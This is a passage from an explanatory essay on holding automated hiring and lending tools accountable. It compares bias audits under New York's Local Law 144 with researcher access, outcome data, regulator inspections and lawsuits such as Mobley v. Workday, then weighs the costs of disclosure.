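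The circumstances were unusually favourable. The researchers chose the test, ran it the same way on every company's software, and published a result that a newspaper could report in one sentence. The companies were competing for the same customers and could improve their software by retraining it on more varied faces. New York's audits have few of these advantages. Employers choose and pay the auditors, the data differ from one audit to the next, and an applicant who wants a job at a particular bank can't easily go elsewhere.

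### What other remedies add

Several other remedies give the job of reading to people with more time, skill or power than an applicant.

| Remedy | What it adds to a published document | What can get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Access for independent researchers | Tests that the company did not choose | The company may refuse, or limit what they publish |
| Records of outcomes | What happened to real people, in a form that allows comparison | The records may lack facts that explain a gap |
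| Inspections by a regulator | Power to demand files, including from those who publish nothing | Too few staff, too little expertise or no will to look |
| Lawsuits | Internal documents, and possibly a remedy for the people harmed | Cost, delay, secrecy orders and early settlements |

The researchers who studied pymetrics needed the company's consent. A legal right of access removes that need. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms to study certain risks, though it does not cover ordinary lenders or employers.

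Outcome data can reveal disparities without a company's consent, as American mortgage records show. Federal law requires most lenders to report their decisions on mortgage applications, along with the applicant's race, and the government publishes much of the data. In 2021 Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner of the news organisation The Markup used more than two million of these records to compare applicants with similar finances. Lenders were 80 per cent more likely to reject Black applicants than similar White ones. The lenders' trade associations objected that the analysis left out credit scores. The government collects the scores but withholds them from the public to protect borrowers' privacy, so the reporters could not answer the objection from the public data, though a regulator with the full records could.

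Regulators can also investigate organizations that have published nothing, which would address null compliance directly. New York already has some of this power. Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows the department to look for violations on its own initiative, and WilmerHale notes that its commissioner can issue subpoenas. But getting the department to use these powers has been difficult. California's training-data law has a similar enforcement problem because it gives no agency the duty to check what developers write.

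### Disclosure through the courts

A lawsuit can compel disclosure from a company that has no duty to publish. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said employers using its screening tools had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He had no code or audit results. But one rejection had arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read the application.

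In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate-impact claims to go ahead. She accepted that a vendor could be liable as the employers' agent if they had handed over part of the hiring decision to its software. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period covered. In July 2025, she ordered the company to identify the customers that had switched on certain AI features. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates.

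*Mobley v. Workday* addresses vendors' responsibility and age discrimination, which New York's Local Law 144 does not. The law puts no duty on vendors, although they build the tools and usually hold the data, and its audits do not cover age. An employer could comply fully with Local Law 144 while its software rejected every applicant over 60.

iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, used software that automatically rejected older applicants. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued after a rejected applicant reapplied with a more recent date of birth and got an interview. The company settled in 2023, as Wright and colleagues note, and agreed to pay $365,000. The applicant's test exposed the rule because the rule was so crude. A model that lowered older applicants' chances by ten percentage points would usually give both applications the same answer.

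Other states are making such cases easier to bring. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that prohibits employers from using AI with a discriminatory effect or using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups, and requires them to disclose that they use AI. From October 2027, a Connecticut law will require employers to name the tool, its purpose and the sources of its data. Applicants there may therefore learn which vendor to investigate, whereas applicants in New York may see impact ratios without learning which job they concern. The Connecticut law requires no bias audit, but a court may consider evidence of anti-bias testing.

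### What more disclosure costs

Checking for group differences requires sensitive data about people. Removing names does not always protect those people, because a rare combination of age, district and loan size may identify someone. If only approved researchers and regulators see the data, the public has to trust what they report.

Companies have legitimate secrets in their code and training methods, and courts can protect them by limiting who sees the documents. These limits also keep the documents from other people the software may have harmed. Trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold selection rates, however, because a rival could not rebuild a model from them.

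Publishing a measure also gives companies a reason to improve their score without fixing the problem. Gerchick and colleagues cite concern about "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor selects the data or the model that gives the best-looking result. An employer could choose a favourable period, or add its figures to a large pool of other employers' data. Requiring every employer to use the same format and report its own results next to the pooled ones would make this harder. Gerchick and colleagues found employers and auditors replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address. They also recommend that employers send every audit to the regulator, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old ones.

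Disclosure burdens readers as well as companies. Wright and colleagues cite research estimating that a person would need hundreds of hours a year to read the privacy policies she encounters, and job seekers would have to read bias audits too. Collecting the audits in one place would shift most of this work to journalists, researchers and officials. A yearly audit also burdens a small firm more than a bank. Pooled audits, which combine data from several employers, exist partly because a small firm has too few applicants for meaningful statistics. Such a firm could contribute its data without presenting the pooled result as evidence about its own hiring.

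The legal risk of honest disclosure is the hardest cost to reduce. As with California's training-data law, paying the penalty can be cheaper than giving someone evidence for a lawsuit. Wright and colleagues calculate that New York's fines could total at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. Legislators could bar anyone from using published audits against the employer, but that would take evidence away from the people disclosure is supposed to help. They could instead raise the penalty for publishing nothing and have enough employers inspected to make it a real threat. Wright and colleagues would also define a covered tool by what it does, such as scoring or ranking applicants, so that an employer could no longer escape the law by describing its decisions differently.
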